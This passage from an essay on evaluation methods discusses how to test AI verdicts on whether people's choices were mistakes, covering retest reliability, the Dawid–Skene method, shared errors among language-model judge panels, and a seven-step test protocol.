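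Consistency also helps to explain differences between groups. The model's accuracy differed by 5.2 points between the political groups it predicted best and worst, and so did people's consistency with their own earlier answers. Without the second survey, readers might have blamed the whole gap on the model. Inconsistency can't explain the model's failure in the economic games, in which people divided real money. Its predictions there were no closer to people's first choices than the average choice of the whole sample was, even though people's own second choices were noticeably closer.

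A model can score higher than a person's retest agreement. Suppose each of her answers to a yes-or-no question matches her reflective view 90 percent of the time, and errors on the two occasions are independent. Her two answers agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the time, but a model that always predicted her reflective view would match either answer 90 percent of the time. To account for this kind of noise, Park and colleagues also report correlations corrected for unreliability, which raises one from 0.64 to 0.74.

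People can also give the same wrong answer twice. The worker who never understood that her employer was adding money will say both times that canceling was not a mistake. She may also remember what she said two weeks ago and repeat it. A high retest rate therefore shows that the answers contain little random noise, but not that they reflect what people would endorse with better information.

### Combining several measures

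In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for combining several reference measures of each choice into one answer without knowing any of the right answers. It estimates each measure's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the measures, then gives the more reliable ones more weight.

A simple version needs three measures. Suppose each is right at some rate, c, whether or not the choice was a mistake. If two of them make separate errors, they agree at a rate a = c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂), which rearranges to

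2a − 1 = (2c₁ − 1)(2c₂ − 1).

Three measures form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown accuracy rates. Suppose self-report and later regret are each right 70 percent of the time and informed re-choice is right 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the method recovers all three rates. Now suppose instead that regret always repeats the self-report because the same bad outcome has influenced both.

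| | Self-report and regret agree | Re-choice agrees with either | Estimated accuracy of self-report and regret | Estimated accuracy of re-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate errors | 58% | 66% | 70% | 90% |
| Regret repeats self-report | 100% | 66% | 100% | 66% |

In the second case, the method rates the two weaker measures as perfect and the best one as poor. Its combined answer matches the self-report and is right 70 percent of the time, which is less often than re-choice alone.

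*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that the Dawid–Skene model's key assumption is that the judges' answers are independent once the truth is fixed. Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests without a definitive test for comparison. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that different tests often measure the same substance in the body, and that ignoring this can bias estimates of both the tests' accuracy and how common the disease is. Some models allow for dependence between tests, but *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers often don't know whether it exists.

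A panel of language models is a cheap substitute for human raters, but its members share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The nine models provided about as much information as two independent judges. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time; if their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02 percent. On the main dataset, the Dawid–Skene method was right slightly less often than a simple majority vote (70.7 versus 72.0 percent). It did slightly better than the vote on another dataset, but far too little to make up for the shared errors.

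Newer and better models still make the same errors as one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding weaker models from other developers gave the panel more independent information, although the three strong models alone still had the most accurate majority vote on that dataset.

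Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy and find which errors they share. For verdicts, the thoroughly studied choices can serve as these examples. A tester should also prefer measures that are likely to fail for different reasons. Outcomes can distort regret, misunderstanding can distort re-choice, and raters' own tastes can distort their judgments. Agreement among all three is much better evidence than agreement among three surveys of the same raters. If the tester knows each measure's error rates, he can correct each one separately, even if their errors aren't independent.

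### A test protocol

A tester could put these pieces together as follows.

1. **Collect real choices.** Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Analysis of 100K Choice Dilemmas*, assembled more than 100,000 dilemmas, mostly from an advice forum on Reddit, and used a language model to extract the two options and the reasons for each. Participants judged 95.5 percent of the extracted options accurate. The topics closely matched those in a survey of Americans. People usually post before they decide, so a tester who recruited new posters could follow them from the start. But nobody posts about a choice she made without thinking, so he also needs ordinary choices from sources such as payroll records, including many that are probably sound.

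2. **Record the person's view first.** Before anyone sees a verdict, each person writes down her opinion of the choice, her reasons and her forecasts, such as the worker's estimate of her chance of reaching seventy.

3. **Lock in the verdicts.** The model gives a probability that each choice was a mistake, or answers that it doesn't have enough information. The tester stores these answers before he collects any reference measure. He also fixes the probability that counts as a flag, since he could otherwise choose the one that gives the best score.

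4. **Assign people at random.** Most get an informed re-choice without seeing the verdict. Others get a placebo re-ask, and a further group sees either the real verdict or a control verdict. The tester varies the order of the information across people. Where the order changes their final views, as it did for Mary and her health plans, he leaves the choice out of the score.

5. **Use several reference measures.** Two weeks later, he asks some of the same people again to estimate the ceiling. After a fixed interval, perhaps a year, he asks about regret, keeping it separate from disappointment with the outcome. Outsiders who don't know the outcome judge the same choices. He also reports how much the missing answers of people who drop out could change the score.

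6. **Correct the scores.** He estimates s and f from planted slips, placebos and the thoroughly studied choices. He then reports the raw precision, the corrected precision, the lower bound with s set to 1, and the range for recall. If people contribute several choices each, he should calculate the margins of error by resampling people rather than choices, much as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resampled whole papers.

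7. **Report each type of choice separately.** Bhatia and colleagues scored the options in each dilemma on 207 attributes, such as money, safety and family closeness, which gives the tester a ready way to sort choices. Many of their dilemmas set money or work against relationships, while few involved religion or physical health, so he would have to recruit more people for those. The worker's cancellation belongs with choices that trade future income against a relative's care. A model could do well on duplicate electricity contracts and still have nothing useful to tell her.
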